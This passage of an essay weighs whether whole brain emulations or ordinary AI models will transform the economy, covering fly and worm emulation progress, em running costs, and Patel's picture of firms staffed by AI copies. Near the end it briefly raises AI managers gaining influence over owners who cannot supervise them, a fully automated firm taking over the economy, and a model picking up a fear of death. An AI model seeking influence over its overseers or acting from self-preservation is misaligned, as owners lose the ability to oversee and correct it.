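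By late 2026 this premise looks wrong. AI systems do skilled work in programming, writing and research, while nobody has emulated even a fly. Halfway to human ability is hard to measure, but it is difficult to place such systems below it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, says a leading model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the memo's appendices, which estimate the staff, microscopes and chips that a brain scan would need. AI is also speeding up brain mapping. In 2018, tracing one neuron through images of a fly's brain took a person 11.2 hours on average. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later project needed only 19 minutes per neuron to correct what software had traced.

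Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026. He may be right that no single team is likely to invent general AI all at once, but that doesn't show that emulations will come first. Several companies improving their models year by year can also reach human ability before anyone emulates a brain.

### Where brain emulation stands

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes. They illustrate the difference with an AI trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the AI would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

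The table gives their figures for four animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Simulation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 in the whole body | All of them | Crawls in a zigzag |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All of them | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 120,000, few of them checked by people | Separate circuits and regions |
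| Human | 86 billion | About 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully checked | 86 billion simplified neurons, 65 to 119 times slower than real time |

The human simulation is less impressive than its size suggests. Its builders used brain scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across, each containing about two million neurons, and estimated how likely each cube was to connect to each of the others. The simulation has the right number of neurons, but they are not wired as they are in any actual person's brain.

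Hanson and Rutt disagree about how much of a brain cell an emulation can leave out, and work on small animals offers some support to each. One team simulated more than 127,000 simplified neurons, connected as they are in a real fly, and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model still predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond, which supports Hanson. In the worm, another team switched on individual neurons and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the wiring because neurons also influence each other through chemicals that travel outside the synapses, which is the kind of complication Rutt expected.

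In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that it joined existing models of the fly's brain and body. Every 15 milliseconds, software passes what the body senses to the brain model, then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body.

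*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the body's control programs could already produce walking and grooming. A script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon concedes that its model largely lacks learning, hormones and the fly's internal state. Hanson advises the company. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he reposted a comment by another adviser, Kenneth Hayworth, who had urged Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

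After researchers released a wiring map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, enthusiasts posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind the videos and found that most of the demonstrations he could check lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

For a human emulation, much more is missing:

- **The wiring.** A scan of a whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill at least 2 zettabytes, more than a million times as much data as the cubic millimetre behind the human figures in the table.
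- **The chemistry.** Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little about which receptors and transmitters a synapse uses, and these affect how strongly it acts.
- **Recordings to test the model against.** Surgeons have recorded about 100 human neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.
- **The rules of learning.** Imaging at this resolution destroys the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses change over several days.

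The last of these may be the hardest. According to the LessWrong memo, an emulation whose synapses never changed might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It couldn't finish an hour's work as a spur. If engineers got the rules for how synapses change slightly wrong, the em might resemble the original on a long course of drugs, with altered moods and a different way of learning. An employer might accept these changes, but the person who volunteered for the scan might not.

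The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Stanford researchers have announced plans to build a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they plan to spend five years collecting the data and that whether the twin is feasible remains in question.

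Other AI could shorten the wait for brain emulation by making brains cheaper to map. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for the images and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons. That is $100 to $300 a neuron, and at the same rate a human brain would cost $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software has cut correction costs to about the cost of imaging, at least for samples of around a cubic millimetre.

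The memo's author thinks general AI would remove this bottleneck, and that the first em might follow in about a year. Most of the remaining work would be physical. Scanning one brain in a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Engineers would want to succeed with mice first, because a failed scan destroys the brain. Ems might therefore arrive soon after general AI, but other software would already be doing the jobs Hanson expects ems to fill.

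### What an em would earn

The memo estimates that one em would need about 20,000 H100s, a type of chip widely used for AI. Simulating fairly realistic neurons requires 1.4 × 10^19 calculations a second. An H100 can do 6.7 × 10^13 of the right kind, which implies about 200,000 chips. Skipping synapses while they are idle saves so much calculation that memory becomes the limit. The data on the synapses fill 3 to 5 petabytes, but 20,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each hold only 1.6 petabytes. The estimate is therefore optimistic unless engineers can compress the data by a factor of two or three.

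At $2 an hour for each chip, the em costs $40,000 an hour to run. It could perhaps think five times as fast as a human, so an hour's worth of human work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

If the price of hardware halved every two years, an em would cost the same as that professional in 11 to 15 years and fall to the earlier examples' $2 an hour in 24 to 29. But cheaper chips also make other AI cheaper. The 20,000 chips that run one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model, or about 200 copies if models become much larger. Whatever chips cost, nobody would run an em for profit unless it earned more than all those copies together.

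If hardware for an em lawyer falls to $2 an hour and an AI model does the same work for a thousandth as much, clients will pay the em no more than a fifth of a cent an hour. Without the model, ems would become scarce if wages fell below subsistence, and the scarcity would push wages back up. But scarcity can't raise the wage if clients can switch to a model. Investors will then stop financing em lawyers, and the clan will shrink until only members with savings or a patron are left.

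Ems might still find work where customers insist on a person. The memo concludes that the case for ems must rest on something only a human can provide, such as a particular person's identity or values. Within those jobs, Hanson's reasoning would apply much as before, with copies of a few popular originals filling most vacancies and driving down each other's pay. No one knows how many such jobs there would be. Even the tenth of world income that Hanson once suggested is a lot to expect from customers who could have the same work done for a thousandth of the price.

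Some people might also pay to become ems in order to go on living. Wealth would then matter more than talent in deciding who was scanned, and a rich em who wanted a long retirement would have little reason to make a million copies.

Developers could conceivably make a cheaper em by training a smaller program to imitate an emulation, much as they already train small AI models to imitate large ones. The memo cites an estimate that the brain's useful work takes roughly a thousandth of the computation a detailed emulation needs. If the whole cost fell in proportion, an em would cost about $40 an hour, well below the human professional but still far above current AI. The author doubts that the imitation would stay faithful to the original over months or years.

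A worldwide halt to AI development might improve the prospects for ems if it allowed work on emulation to continue. The memo puts the probability that the world agrees to such a halt and finds ems useful at about 1 percent. Even then, employers could keep using the AI models they already had.

The hardware estimates also suggest a limit on how fast ems could run. Chips that share an emulation must exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of the em's time. At 1,000 times human speed, Hanson's typical case, they would have a tenth of a microsecond for each step, but a message takes about a microsecond to make a round trip across the network. If ems ran only five times as fast as humans, a two-year era would give them ten years of history instead of two thousand. Caplan's calculation, in which a hundred generations of ems a year threaten human property, would no longer hold. Hanson,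 however, expects hardware built specially for ems, which might do better than chips designed for other purposes.

### Which parts need a human mind

Hanson has never tied his whole argument to brains. In his talk, he says that any robot that can be stored as a computer file can last indefinitely with upkeep, travel at the speed of light, and be copied. Once factories can cheaply make robots that do everything workers do, he expects wages to fall to the cost of making the robots, which he puts well below what a human needs to live on.

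The argument about wages gets simpler without human minds. An AI model needs no leisure, and a company can run another copy of it without the consent it would need from the lawyer. As with a clan, training also costs less per copy when there are more copies.

The argument that a few winners would dominate only partly holds if other AI comes first. Employers would still prefer the best worker they could copy. But Hanson calculated the best clan's lead of about 3 percent from the spread of talent among ten billion people, and AI developers don't choose from a fixed population. One developer could get far ahead of its rivals, or the rivals could catch up within months, so we can't use the 3 percent to estimate how far ahead the best model would be.

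Hanson's predictions about character depend much more on human minds. He expects competition to select among attitudes that people already have, because engineers can't redesign an em. AI developers, however, choose what a model learns and can change the model afterwards. The memo's author argues that predictable behaviour is much easier to build into an AI system than to get by copying a brain, and that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model. Caplan thought employers would search humanity for docile, robot-like workers. With AI, they can try to make such workers directly, though they may not get exactly what they intended.

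AI models have no obvious counterpart to the married, religious early risers in Hanson's book, or to the fear of death that a spur has to overcome. A model trained on human writing might pick up something like that fear, though.

### Companies staffed by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the copying argument to AI. Besiroglu and Erdil, who also worked with Barnett on the future of wages, helped him with the essay. Patel says he isn't writing about emulations of existing humans, and he gives himself a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

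Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each as good as the company's best human engineers. Because Google would train them only once, it could afford to give them the equivalent of several doctorates and decades of business experience. It could copy whole teams that had worked well together, as Hanson expects em employers to do. It could also replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. These copies would review every piece of code and answer every customer.

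These AI copies could merge what they learn in different jobs, which Hanson doubted Shulman's superorganisms of ems could easily do. Patel expects a central AI to send out specialised copies and then absorb their knowledge, through written summaries or direct changes to the numbers that make up the model. If he is right, a company of AI copies could keep its members alike without losing what each had learned. If merging turns out to be difficult, the company would have to choose, as a clan would, between copies that agree and copies that specialise.

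Patel also assumes that the copies would all work for the company's profit. Human copies might not, like the lawyer who undercuts her own clan by a cent. An AI company can prevent this more easily because it owns every copy and sets one price for all of them, though a thief could still steal the model and sell the same work for less. Patel expects intellectual property to become more valuable because, when anyone can copy skilled labour, a company's remaining advantage is the knowledge and data that its rivals lack.

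Patel considers whether the first fully automated company would take over the whole economy. Companies exist partly because dealing with outsiders is costly, and copies that understand each other perfectly would make it cheaper to do everything in-house. He therefore expects much larger firms. He doesn't think a complete takeover is inevitable, because a company that stops competing can no longer use profits and losses to judge whether its plans are any good.

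An AI model differs from a clan most clearly in who gets paid. In the earlier example economy, ems kept 8 of every 100 units of output after paying for hardware, so even the poorest clan could save something. An AI model earns no wages, so the 8 units go to its owner. A single model could do half of all the work in the world and still own nothing after two years, whereas the lawyer's clan owned 31 percent of all capital.

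Political power could diverge from ownership, though. Shulman and Bostrom's warnings about mass-produced voters cover digital minds of every kind, and a developer who can train a voter's opinions doesn't need to find a willing supporter to copy. Even without votes, AI managers could gain influence over the companies that own them. In a footnote, Patel worries that these managers would know everything about the business while its shareholders knew roughly nothing. Human owners of em companies would have the same trouble supervising their managers, although they might be able to motivate an em with a salary.
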